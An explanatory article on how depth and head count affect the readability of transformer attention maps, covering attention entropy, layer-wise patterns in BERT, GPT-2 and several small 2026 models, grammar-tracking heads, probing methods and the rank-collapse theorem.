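# How depth and the number of attention heads affect the interpretability of transformer attention maps

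## What does an attention map show, and when is it readable?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or patches of an image) and computes a vector for each one that depends on the others. Most large language models are transformers. Tokens influence one another through attention, which gives each token a set of weights that determine how much it draws from each token in the sequence. The table of these weights is called an attention map.

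Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* and mentioned, as a side benefit, that attention might make models easier to interpret. Unlike most numbers inside a neural network, an attention weight has an obvious meaning. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, describe it as how much one word counts when the model computes the next vector for another.

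A transformer has many attention maps, however, because every layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Whether a person can still learn anything from the maps of a deep model with many heads depends partly on how attention behaves and partly on what "readable" means.

### How one head makes a map

In the example "Cats chase small birds", each of the four tokens reaches the attention head as a vector. The head multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, describes the query as the information a position seeks, the key as the information it offers, and the value as the content itself. These descriptions are only memory aids, since all three vectors are lists of numbers.

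The row of the map for "chase" comes about as follows.

1. Take the dot product of the query of "chase" with each of the four keys, which gives four scores.
2. Divide each score by √d, where d is the head dimension, the length of the query and key vectors.
3. Apply the softmax: raise e to the power of each score, then divide by the total. The result is four positive weights that sum to 1, and these are the row.
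4. Average the four value vectors, using the row as weights. This average is the head's output at "chase".

With one row per token in the matrices Q, K and V, the whole procedure fits on a line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The attention map is the output of the softmax. Suppose d is 64, and the query of "chase" scores 36.6 higher with "Cats" than with each of the other three tokens. Dividing by √d = 8 reduces this difference to 4.575, and e^4.575 is about 97. "Cats" therefore gets about 97 times the weight of each other token, so the weights are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01.

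The division by √d affects how sharp a map looks. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so without the division, longer vectors would produce larger scores and spikier rows. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that very large scores leave the softmax with almost no gradient to learn from. Under the same assumption about queries and keys, it also keeps a wide head from looking sharper than a narrow one merely because of its width.

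An attention map has two limits. Each row has to sum to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. In language models this is often the first token, which is then called an attention sink. The map also covers only steps 1 to 3, so it shows where a head attends but not what it copies. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the two are separable. For example, a head that puts a weight of 0.97 on a token whose value vector is close to zero copies almost nothing from it.

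### Heads, layers and the residual stream

The heads of a layer work in parallel, each with its own matrices and therefore its own map. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because one head has only one set of weights per token, so a single head that attends from "chase" to both its subject and its object must blend them. In their description, the layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as letting each head add its own contribution separately, which makes it easier to study heads one at a time.

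After attention, each layer applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately. Attention and the feed-forward network both add their outputs to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. Ignoring a rescaling step (layer normalisation), the stream at any depth is the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

In a layer 1 attention map, the column labeled "birds" stands for the word "birds". In layer 10, the column has the same label but stands for the vector at that position after nine layers have added information to it, much of it from other tokens. A weight of 0.97 on "birds" in layer 10 is therefore a weight on this combined information, not on the word alone.

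Designers usually set the head dimension to the model's width divided by the number of heads, which keeps the amount of computation close to that of one full-width head. The original transformer had width 512 and 8 heads, so its head dimension was 64. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* gives 768 / 12 = 64 for the base version of BERT, a text encoder from 2018, and 12,288 / 96 = 128 for GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Under this convention, an experiment can't vary the head count alone, because doubling it either halves the head dimension or doubles the model's width. Comparing BERT with GPT-3 makes the effect of head count even harder to isolate, since depth, head dimension and width all change with it.

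The number of maps grows quickly with depth and head count. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 maps for every input. On a passage of 128 tokens, each map holds 16,384 weights, or about 2.4 million in all. GPT-3, with 96 layers of 96 heads, produces 9,216 maps per input. Nobody reads all of these, so people pick out a few or reduce the maps to summary numbers, and their conclusions then depend heavily on which summary they choose.

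### Encoders and decoders

Vaswani and colleagues built their translation model from an encoder and a decoder, and later models often keep only one. In an encoder such as BERT, every token can attend to every other, while in a decoder such as GPT-3, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A decoder learns by predicting the next token, and it would learn little if it could attend to that token during training. It therefore sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes those attention weights zero.

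So in a decoder, half of the map is blank by design. "Chase" can attend to "Cats" but not to "birds". "Cats" can attend only to itself, so its row reads 1, 0, 0, 0 regardless of what the model has learned. Early rows look sharp because they have few tokens to attend to, while every row can attend to the first token. Comparisons of sharpness between encoder and decoder maps have to account for this.

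### Entropy, and what averaging does to it

The usual measure of sharpness is attention entropy. For a row with weights a₁ to aₙ it is

H = −(a₁ ln a₁ + … + aₙ ln aₙ)

Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. A row's entropy ranges from 0, when all its weight is on one token, to ln n, when its weight is spread evenly over n tokens.

For the four tokens above, an even row (0.25 each) has entropy ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The row 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 has entropy 0.17. Raising e to the entropy gives a rough count of the tokens the attention is spread over, which is 4 for the even row and about 1.2 for the sharp one. In one of the broader results from BERT-base, Clark and colleagues measured 3.89 nats in the last layer for the special token at the start of the input, on passages of up to 128 tokens. That is as wide as an even spread over 49 tokens.

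Suppose a layer has two heads. In the row for "chase", one head puts 0.97 of its attention on "Cats", the subject, and the other puts 0.97 on "birds", the object. Each row has an entropy of 0.17 nats. Many plots show the average over heads, which here is 0.49, 0.01, 0.01, 0.49, with an entropy of 0.79 nats. If two more equally sharp heads focus on "chase" and "small", the average over all four heads is exactly even, with an entropy of 1.39 nats, the highest possible for four tokens. A diffuse average is therefore not evidence that the individual heads are diffuse, and the risk of mistaking sharp heads for diffuse ones grows with the number of heads averaged.

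The entropy of the two heads' average exceeds the mean of their separate entropies by 0.79 − 0.17 = 0.62. This difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Clark and colleagues used to measure how far apart BERT's heads are. It is 0 when two heads attend identically and reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69, when they attend to no tokens in common.

### Diffuse, concentrated, homogeneous, grouped

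Entropy is computed for one row at a time, so it doesn't measure whether different rows attend to different things. Applying the same subtraction to the rows of a single map does measure this. The entropy of the average row minus the mean entropy of the rows is the mutual information between query and key, which is zero when every token has the same row. Four small maps show why both numbers are necessary.

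| Map over four tokens | Mean row entropy | Mutual information | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every row even | 1.39 | 0 | diffuse and homogeneous |
| Every row puts 0.97 on the same token | 0.17 | 0 | concentrated and homogeneous |
| Every row puts 0.97 on a different token | 0.17 | 1.22 | concentrated, not homogeneous |
| Tokens 1 and 2 split their weight evenly between themselves, and so do 3 and 4 | 0.69 | 0.69 | grouped |

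The two middle maps have the same entropy, but each token attends to a different source in one, while all tokens attend to the same source in the other. In the second case, the head adds the same vector at every position. A fall in head entropy from one layer to the next is therefore not enough to tell which pattern has developed.

Maps can also be homogeneous across heads or layers, when different heads produce nearly the same map. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of training an image transformer without labels: contrastive learning, in which the model learns to match two altered views of one picture, and masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden patches. In the later layers of the contrastive model, patches from different places in the picture had almost identical maps, and so did different heads. Most of these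 maps still traced the outline of the object, so a map can be homogeneous and have a recognisable shape. The comparison held the architecture fixed and varied the training objective, so it does not isolate the effect of depth or head count.

For language models, the standard vocabulary of shapes comes from Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*. They sorted BERT-base's maps into five classes:

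- vertical: stripes, where all rows attend to the same few columns, mostly BERT's special tokens
- diagonal: attention to the previous or next token
- vertical and diagonal together
- block: attention within each of two sentences
- heterogeneous: everything else, with no distinct structure

Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 maps by hand, trained a small image classifier on them (F1 score 0.86), and used it to classify the rest. Depending on the task, 32% to 61% of maps were classified as heterogeneous. The researchers expected to find linguistic structure, if there was any, in this class, whereas the striped maps mostly reflected position and punctuation-like markers. All the maps came from models with 12 layers of 12 heads, so the percentages do not show the effect of adding layers or heads.

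In the terms of the table, a vertical stripe is concentrated and homogeneous. A block is grouped attention. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) describes the block pattern as uniform attention over a sentence. Papers use these terms inconsistently. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) applies "homogeneous" to heads whose weights are spread fairly evenly, which is what "diffuse" means here, whereas the homogeneous maps of Park and colleagues were focused on outlines. In *The geometry of BERT* (2025), a diagonal map shows tokens attending to themselves, an "open gate" that passes each token's own information along, while attention to neighbours appears as a line just above or below the diagonal.

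### Three senses of "readable"

An attention map is readable if a person can see a pattern in it. Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT-base that put, on average, more than half of their weight on the previous token. On a plot, this pattern appears as a clean line next to the diagonal, which people can spot without training.

A map is functional if a person can state what the head does. A picture isn't enough evidence for this, because the description must hold up on new sentences. For each word, Clark and colleagues took the other word that a head weighted most as its prediction, then scored the predictions against newspaper sentences with grammatical annotation. The tenth head of layer 8 picked the correct verb for a direct object 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for a rule that always picks the word two places to the left. This head's map may not show a neat line, because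 the distance between verbs and objects varies.

An attention map is faithful if its weights track what changed the output. BERT's attention to its separator token, which marks the end of each piece of text, is easy to read but apparently not faithful. In layers 6 to 10, separators receive more than half of all attention, though an even spread would give each of them less than 1%. But when Clark and colleagues computed how much the model's error would change if those weights changed slightly, they found very small values from layer 5 onwards. They suspect that a head attends to the separator when its function does not apply. In the verb-finding head, for example, words other than nouns mostly attend there. The small values are good evidence that these weights have little effect on the output, but not conclusive, because a gradient measures only the effect of a slight change. For this reason,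 Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, prefer to remove a head entirely and see what the model can no longer do.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw a similar line between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because highlighted content words indicate a correct answer, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached it. They therefore argue that human judgement cannot test for faithfulness. They also doubt that any method will ever be faithful without exception, and prefer to ask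 how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs. For attention maps, we also need to ask in which layer and which head.

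## How do maps change from early to late layers in language models?

In BERT, GPT-2 and several newer small models, attention tends to be broadest near the input, and after that its entropy rises and falls in ways that differ from model to model. These measurements mostly contradict the common claim that attention grows more diffuse with depth, although the claim does hold for some models, such as a six-layer one with nearly uniform upper maps. The claim is plausible because the vectors in later layers already blend information from many tokens, so it may matter little which position a head attends to. But a late head can still put nearly all its weight on one position, even when the vectors it reads are blended.

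These measurements mostly compare layers within one trained model, such as layer 2 with layer 11, so they don't show how adding layers would change the maps. Testing that would require models that differ only in their number of layers, but the models researchers have compared usually also differ in size, training data and much else.

### BERT and GPT-2

The early evidence comes from BERT-base and GPT-2 small, which both have 12 layers of 12 heads. Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments and averaged the entropy of the rows in each head's attention map. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, spread their attention very broadly. These heads typically put at most 10% of their weight on any one word, so their output is roughly an average over the whole sentence. As an exception, the start token attends very broadly in the last layer. Clark and colleagues attribute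 this to BERT's training, which uses that token's final vector to judge whether the second passage follows the first.

In BERT's later layers, attention often goes to marker tokens and punctuation. Early heads attend most to the start token, middle heads to the separator, and deep heads to full stops and commas. These tokens often receive more than half of a head's weight. Heads that attend mainly to a neighbouring token are more common in the early layers. Four of the five heads that put over half of their weight on the next token are in the first three layers.

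In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) measured attention in GPT-2 small, a decoder, on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. On average, 57% of attention went to the first token, and in some heads more than 97% did. They regarded this as the default when no other token is relevant to a head, and excluded attention to the first token from their analysis.

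That choice greatly affects entropy. A row that puts 0.85 on the first token and 0.05 on each of three others has an entropy of 0.59 nats. If we drop the first token and rescale the rest to sum to 1, the weight is split evenly over three tokens and the entropy rises to 1.10 nats, the maximum for three tokens. Vig and Belinkov also skipped rows with over 90% on the first token, to keep tiny remainders from distorting the averages. Many heads in GPT-2's first two layers still had high entropy, much as in BERT.

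Vig and Belinkov also measured attention distance and dependency alignment, which entropy does not capture. Attention distance is how many tokens apart the attending token and the token it attends to are, averaged using the attention weights. Dependency alignment is the share of attention that links words in a direct grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. Suppose the row for "birds" in "Cats chase small birds" puts 0.5 on "chase", 0.4 on "small" and 0.1 on "birds" itself after we drop the first token. The distance is 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.4 tokens. "Birds" is the object of "chase", and "small" describes "birds", so the alignment is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

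Distance was greatest in the deepest layers. It was shortest in layers 3 to 5, and alignment peaked in those same layers. Vig and Belinkov call them the middle layers, though in a stack of 12 they belong to the lower half. (The paper numbers layers from 0, so there they are layers 2 to 4.)

The alignment result is weaker than it looks because most grammatical relations are short. In this corpus, two adjacent tokens have a 42% chance of being in a dependency relation, compared with 7% at a distance of 5 tokens and 2% at 10. A head can therefore score well just by attending to nearby tokens. The best-aligned head in the model attends to the previous token regardless of the sentence, and its alignment of 0.42 matches the rate for adjacent tokens. Vig and Belinkov's baseline is the share of all token pairs that are in a relation, which doesn't account for distance. Across heads, alignment and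 attention distance correlate at −0.73, so the peak in layers 3 to 5 may reflect attention to nearby tokens more than grammar.

Heads that attend over longer distances tend to spread their attention more widely (the correlation is 0.61), but there are exceptions. The head with the longest mean distance (14.2 tokens, in sentences that average 27.7) has an entropy of only 0.41 nats. It is in layer 6 and links words in repeated phrases. The first two layers attend over longer distances than layers 3 to 5, probably because their diffuse heads average over everything. In the deepest layers, several heads follow specific patterns. One attends from an acronym to the phrase it abbreviates. Another attends from a comma to the place name before it, which likely helps GPT-2 predict the state or country that follows. The five heads that attend most to proper nouns are all in the last three layers, while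 the top five for determiners such as "the" are all in the first four.

### Small models measured in 2026

In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026) recorded the attention of four decoders with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters as they answered TruthfulQA, 790 questions that test whether answers are true and not merely plausible. The table gives the layers with the lowest and highest mean entropy.

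| Model | Layers | Most concentrated layer | Most diffuse layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | layer 3 (1.02) | layer 1 (2.79) |
| Gemma-3-1B | 26 | layer 18 (1.31) | layer 9 (3.05) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28 | layer 1 (1.20) | layer 8 (2.45) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | layer 25 (0.84) | layer 2 (3.15) |

None of the four models has its most diffuse layer in the second half of the stack, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that attention spreads out with depth. Attention doesn't steadily narrow in all of them either, since the DeepSeek model's attention is most concentrated in layer 1. That model has the same number of layers as Qwen3-1.7B, whose attention is broadest in the second layer, so the number of layers alone can't determine how concentration changes with depth.

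Comparing entropies across the rows of the table is less reliable than comparing layers within a row, because the models' answers differ in length. The DeepSeek model's answers averaged 26 tokens and Qwen3's averaged 431, and attention can spread over more tokens in a longer text. In all four models, attention was more diffuse in the last fifth of an answer than in the first fifth. Answer length doesn't affect the order of layers within a model, because they all process the same text.

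Llama's attention starts broad, narrows almost at once, widens in the middle layers and narrows again. Layer 1 is the most diffuse, followed by layers 8, 9, 7 and 10, with entropies from 2.3 to 2.8. Layers 3 and 2 are the most concentrated, followed by layers 14, 13 and 16, with entropies from 1.0 to 1.4. Adeseye and colleagues describe the early layers as tending to be diffuse and some of the deeper ones as concentrated, which is only partly right because layers 2 and 3 are also early.

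Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found nearly the same profile in the base version of this model, before instruction tuning. On Wikipedia text, its entropy was low at layer 3 (0.91 nats), peaked at layer 8 (2.25 nats) and was low again at layer 14. The two groups used different texts and different versions of the model, so their agreement suggests that the profile is a stable property of the model rather than a result of the particular prompts.

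Other models have quite different profiles. In OPT-1.3B, a decoder from Meta, Dangal and Shakya found that entropy fell steadily from 3.91 nats at layer 1, equivalent to attention spread evenly over 50 tokens, to 0.79 nats at layer 23, equivalent to about two tokens. GPT-2's entropy rose and fell across layers, and its last layer was diffuse. OPT-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B are about the same size, and both compute 32 maps per layer, so the number of maps doesn't explain why their profiles differ. Depth might, since OPT has 24 layers and Llama has 16, but the two models also encode position differently. OPT adds a learned vector for each position to the input, while Llama builds relative position into the attention scores.

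Dangal and Shakya also measured how attention falls off with distance, averaging over all layers and heads. The weight a token gives to the position 50 tokens back was 10% of the weight it gives to the position 5 tokens back in GPT-2 (12 layers), 15% in Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) and 21% in OPT-1.3B (24 layers). They conclude that attention falls off more slowly in deeper models, and report that Llama-3.2-3B, with 28 layers, fits the pattern. Four models are few for such a conclusion, and they differ in more than depth. GPT-2 is a tenth the size of the next smallest, and Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B, which are similar in size, encode position differently.

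Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Growing Transformer*, come closer to a controlled comparison. They measured Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, which both have 28 layers of 16 heads but differ in width (1,024 and 2,048). On 11 benchmarks of mathematics, code, general knowledge and long documents, corresponding heads in the two models had very similar entropies. Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers of 32 heads, showed a different pattern. Chen and colleagues infer that the pattern is closely tied to the number of layers and heads.

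The comparison shows that a model can double in width without much change to its entropy pattern, but not that the layer and head counts produce the pattern. The two Qwen3 models also belong to the same family and presumably share much of their training, while Llama differs from them in family as well as depth and head count. Separating the effects of family from those of layer and head counts would require models from one family with different counts, or models from different families with the same counts. The DeepSeek model in the table has as many layers as Qwen3-1.7B but a very different profile, which casts some doubt on layer count as the cause.

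Chen and colleagues report that layer-level entropy follows a common pattern in all three models. It drops sharply in the first layers, rises and falls through the middle, then rises once more before a final decline. They measured only the last row of each map, the row for the token from which the model predicts the next one, so other rows may look different. They divided the row's entropy by ln n to make prompts of different lengths comparable.

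The same group trained a model with 16 layers and 16 heads per layer from scratch and tracked the entropy of each head's attention. Throughout training, every head in the first layer spread its attention almost evenly across tokens. Heads in the deeper layers soon differed from one another in entropy, while those in the shallower layers diverged more slowly. This was a single training run of one model, but it suggests that attention in the first layer can be diffuse from the start of training.

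### The effect of training

Some of the clearest evidence on what shapes attention patterns across layers concerns training rather than architecture. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned three models on puzzles that require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids. One was an encoder-decoder, in which some decoder heads attend to the encoder's output. After training on small grids, these heads stayed diffuse through much of the stack, with an entropy of about 4.6 to 6.3 nats. After training on large grids, their entropy fell sharply from the middle layers onwards, to about 1 nat at the end.

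The number of layers and heads was the same in both cases, and changing the training data alone made the attention maps in the upper half of the layers concentrated instead of diffuse.

In the other two models, self-attention became more concentrated with depth under both kinds of training. Qwen3-1.7B's attention entropy began at 4 to 4.4 nats and fell in the final layers. The third model was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. Its entropy began at 5.5 to 6 nats, fell quickly to 2 or 3, and dropped again around layer 20. Nishat and colleagues measured this on only two puzzles, chosen because all three models solved them after training on large grids and failed them after training on small ones. They present the profiles as case studies. Because they tested only one model of each type, the differences between types could have many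 causes.

The evidence for larger models is more limited. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when extended reasoning fails, reports mean attention entropy of 3.87 to 4.03 for three models with 32 layers, and 4.18 and 4.21 for two with 80. Attention is slightly more diffuse on average in the deeper models, but they are also much larger, and an average over all layers doesn't show which layers account for the difference. The study also found that in Llama-3.3-70B, higher entropy correlated with lower accuracy on individual steps, more strongly in the last quarter of the layers (−0.74) than in the first (−0.42). These correlations don't show whether diffuse attention causes the mistakes.

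### When low entropy is only a sink

A head that puts all its weight on the first token has an entropy near zero, so falling entropy does not necessarily show that deep heads are focusing on informative tokens. Vig and Belinkov removed the first token before computing entropy, but Chen and colleagues' formula includes it.

Chen and colleagues found three heads in Qwen3-0.6B, in layers 4, 25 and 28, whose entropy was consistently very low on a scale from 0 to 1. They describe such heads as mostly attention sinks, but they also say the weight stays close to the diagonal, which would be ordinary attention to nearby tokens. Their account is therefore not entirely clear. The four heads with consistently high entropy were all in the first two layers. Their attention was broad but selective, and often fell on words that mattered for the answer.

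Heads with diffuse maps can matter far more to performance than heads with concentrated maps. Switching off the four diffuse heads cut the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 32 to 7, while switching off the three concentrated heads cut it only to 29. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the score fell from 50.5 to 18 without the diffuse heads and to 46 without the concentrated ones.

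But three of the four diffuse heads are in layer 1, and every later layer depends on what layer 1 produces. For comparison, Chen and colleagues also switched off two random sets of four heads, and neither set included a head from layer 1. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a head being diffuse from the effect of it being in an early layer.

Larger models also have heads that attend almost entirely to one token. In *From Rigid to Dynamic*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In some heads, which they call rigid, entropy never exceeded 0.00001, so all the other tokens together received less than a millionth of the weight. In the rest, entropy varied widely within a text. A head could be rigid on one text and not on another.

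This makes any profile of layer averages harder to interpret. A layer's mean entropy can fall because a few more of its heads concentrate on one token, while the others attend as broadly as before. The mean may also change with the text. However, Xu and colleagues' estimates are rough because, to save computation, they used a compressed map built from the largest and smallest query and key values in each stretch of text. Their published algorithm also omits the division by √d, which would make rows look sharper than they are.

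### Scoring single heads on grammar

Entropy measures how widely a head attends, but not what it attends to. Clark and colleagues therefore applied the test they used for their verb-finding head to all 144 heads and many grammatical relations. The test counts the word a head weights most heavily as its prediction. Because BERT splits about 8% of words into several tokens, they first summed the weights going to each word's tokens and averaged the weights coming from them. The baseline for each relation was the best rule of the form "always pick the word k places away".

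| Relation | Layer of best head | Accuracy (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner to its noun | 8 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Passive auxiliary to its verb | 4 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessor to the thing possessed | 7 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition to its object | 9 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject to its verb | 8 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Verb particle to its verb | 6 | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Noun modifier to its noun | 4 | 70.4 | 70.2 |

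The baselines matter as much as the accuracies. One head is 99.1% accurate on verb particles, but always picking the previous word is 91.4% accurate. The head for noun modifiers beats its baseline by only 0.2 points. The determiner, passive and preposition heads are far more accurate than any fixed-offset baseline, so position alone can't explain what they do.

Clark and colleagues chose the best of 144 heads for each relation, which favours heads that scored well by chance. This could explain the smallest margins, but hardly gaps of 40 points.

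No single head identified grammatical relations well in general. In a dependency analysis, every word except the main one has a parent, the word it attaches to. For example, the parent of "small" is "birds", and the parent of "birds" is "chase". The best single head found the right parent for 34.5% of words, against 26.3% for always picking the next word. Specialised heads are therefore readable one relation at a time, and even then they match textbook grammar only loosely. In "the cat's tail", for example, the annotators attach "cat" to "tail", but in the head for possessors, "'s" attends to "tail", which Clark and colleagues counted as correct.

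Clark and colleagues also tested coreference, where a later phrase such as "she" refers to something already mentioned. One head in layer 5 attended most to a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Picking the nearest mention was right 27% of the time, matching the main word of the phrase was right 52% of the time, and a system of four hand-written rules was right 69% of the time. The head did comparatively well on phrases built around ordinary nouns, at 58% against 40% for word matching. They suggest the head can match synonyms.

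All of these specialised heads are in layers 4 to 9 of 12, so BERT's middle layers seem to be where attention best tracks grammar. Vig and Belinkov found that this tracking peaks a little earlier in GPT-2, in layers 3 to 5, but their measure also gives higher scores to heads that attend to nearby words. Clark and colleagues avoid mistaking this for grammar more reliably, because they compare each head with a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed offset.

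### Probes on many maps and on hidden states

If the work of parsing is spread over many heads, testing them one by one will underestimate what the maps contain. Clark and colleagues therefore trained a probe on all 144 maps at once. It scores each word i as a possible parent of word j:

score(i, j) = Σₖ (wₖ αᵏᵢⱼ + uₖ αᵏⱼᵢ)

Here αᵏᵢⱼ is head k's attention weight from word i to word j, and αᵏⱼᵢ is its weight from word j to word i. A softmax over all candidate words i turns the scores into probabilities. BERT stays fixed, and training sets only wₖ and uₖ, which are two numbers per head, or 288 in all.

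In a second version of the probe, these numbers depend on the two words, so for "the" and "cat" the probe can rely mostly on the determiner head in layer 8. This version takes in a GloVe vector for each word, which is a description of the word learned from large amounts of text that stays the same in every sentence. It found the right parent for 77% of words, more than twice the share of the best single head.

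Together, BERT's attention maps hold a good deal of information about grammar that no single map shows. The probe can detect this information, but a person can't easily see it by looking at the maps. They would have to combine 144 maps using weights that change from one word pair to the next. Because the probe uses all the layers together, its score can't be attributed to any particular layer.

The structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, uses the residual stream instead. It learns a linear transformation of the vectors in one layer so that the distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in the grammatical tree. In "Cats chase small birds", "Cats" and "small" are three steps apart, through "chase" and "birds". Because the probe uses one layer at a time, researchers can compare layers with it. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Clark and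 colleagues' 77%, because it recovers which words are connected but not which is the parent.

Vig and Belinkov cite two probing studies from 2019 in which a transformer's middle layers were the most predictive of syntactic dependencies. Clark and colleagues found specialised heads in roughly the same layers. Probing and attention analysis need not favour exactly the same layer, though, because the residual stream can carry information upwards. For example, a probe may find information in layer 8 that a head in layer 5 moved to a word, even if no head in layer 8 attends to grammatically related words.

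The 2026 measurements don't show whether larger models have the same peak, because they record how widely heads attend, not which words they link. A middle layer can be diffuse on average and still contain one very precise head. The middle-layer result for grammar therefore rests mainly on models from 2018 and 2019 that are tiny by current standards.

### Did the probe learn the answer itself?

A trained probe can score well with little help from the model under study. Given enough examples, it may learn for itself that "the" is a determiner and that determiners attach to the right. The single-head test avoids this problem because it involves no training. The 288-number probe also has little scope to learn such rules because, unlike the version with GloVe vectors, it doesn't receive the words as input.

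Clark and colleagues compared their probe on BERT's attention maps with two baselines. The first was a small network trained on the GloVe vectors and the distances between words, without any attention maps. The second was the full probe trained on maps from a BERT that kept its learned word and position vectors but had random weights in all its layers. The probe on the real maps clearly beat both, which is good evidence that it was using something BERT had learned.

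Hewitt and Liang proposed another check, the control task, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They keep the model but replace each word's real label with a random one that stays the same in all sentences, so "cats" might always be 7 and "chase" always 3. Language models aren't trained on these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang subtract the probe's accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real task and call the difference selectivity. Suppose one probe scores 90% on grammar and 85% on random labels, while another scores 85% and 40%. The second probe is less accurate on grammar but is better evidence about the model, because its selectivity is 45 points rather than 5.

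Which layer ranks highest can depend on whether probes are compared by accuracy or selectivity. Hewitt and Liang tested part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a recurrent network that predates BERT. Probes on its first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but much less selective. Small differences in probe accuracy are therefore weak evidence that one layer holds more grammatical information than another.

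## Why does stacking attention layers pull tokens together?

An attention head outputs weighted averages, and averaging makes things more alike. After enough layers, every token can end up with nearly the same vector, a state that researchers call rank collapse. It would make attention maps useless to read. A head computes its scores from the token vectors, so if those are all the same, every key gets the same score and the softmax spreads each row evenly. (In models that build position into the scores, such as Llama, some pattern by distance would remain.)

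The maps of trained models look quite different. Their later layers often concentrate attention on a few tokens, largely because the residual stream keeps tokens apart.

If three tokens have the single-number vectors 0, 3 and 6, a head that attends evenly and copies values unchanged outputs their average, 3, at every position. Without a residual stream, all three tokens become 3 after one layer, and no later layer can distinguish them.

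With a residual stream, the layer adds the mean, 3, to each of the tokens 0, 3 and 6, which gives 3, 6 and 9. The mean is now 6, so the next layer gives 9, 12 and 15. Neighbouring tokens stay 3 apart, but the mean doubles in every layer. After 12 layers the tokens are 12,285, 12,288 and 12,291, and their differences relative to the mean are 1/4096 of what they were. For real vectors, which have many entries, the relative differences matter most, because layer normalisation rescales each vector before the next layer processes it.

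Even attention is the extreme case. A head whose map is a clean diagonal, with each token attending only to itself, mixes nothing.

### The rank collapse theorem

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved how fast tokens converge when a network consists of attention alone. Let X be the table with one row per token. Its residual (unrelated to the residual stream) is what remains after subtracting the same vector x from every row:

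res(X) = X − 1xᵀ

Here 1 is a column of ones, and x is the vector that makes the remainder as small as possible. For the tokens 0, 3 and 6, x is 3 and the residual is −3, 0 and 3. The residual is zero exactly when all tokens are identical, in which case the table has rank 1 at most. For L layers of H heads, without skip connections or feed-forward blocks, the theorem states:

‖res(output)‖ ≤ (4βH / √d)^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖res(X)‖^(3^L)

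Here d is the head dimension, and β is an upper limit on the size of the heads' weights. The size ‖·‖ of a table is the square root of the product of its largest column sum and its largest row sum, both computed from absolute values.

Dong and colleagues call the convergence doubly exponential because the exponent in their bound on the residual itself grows exponentially with depth. If 4βH/√d is 0.5 and the residual starts at 1, the bound is 0.5 after one layer, 0.06 after two, 0.0001 after three and less than 10⁻¹² after four. If each layer only halved the residual, it would still be 0.06 after four layers.

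In the bound, the number of heads, H, only multiplies the base. More heads loosen the bound, and at a fixed model width they also shrink d, which loosens it further. But a looser upper bound doesn't mean tokens converge more slowly. The bound guarantees collapse for small residuals when 4βH is less than √d, but Dong and colleagues saw collapse well outside this range. The theorem therefore isolates the effect of depth, but we can infer little from it about the effect of head count.

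The speed comes from attention depending on the same vectors that it averages. Write each token as the common vector x plus its own difference rᵢ. The score between tokens i and j then has four parts:

- x with x, and rᵢ with x, which are the same for every j, so the softmax cancels them
- x with rⱼ, which is the same in every row
- rᵢ with rⱼ, the only part that makes rows differ from one another

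If the differences are around 0.1, the last part is around 0.01. The head applies this map to the differences, so its outputs differ by only around 0.001. In this example, the rows of the map also become alike before the weights within each row become even, because the part that all rows share is larger, at around 0.1.

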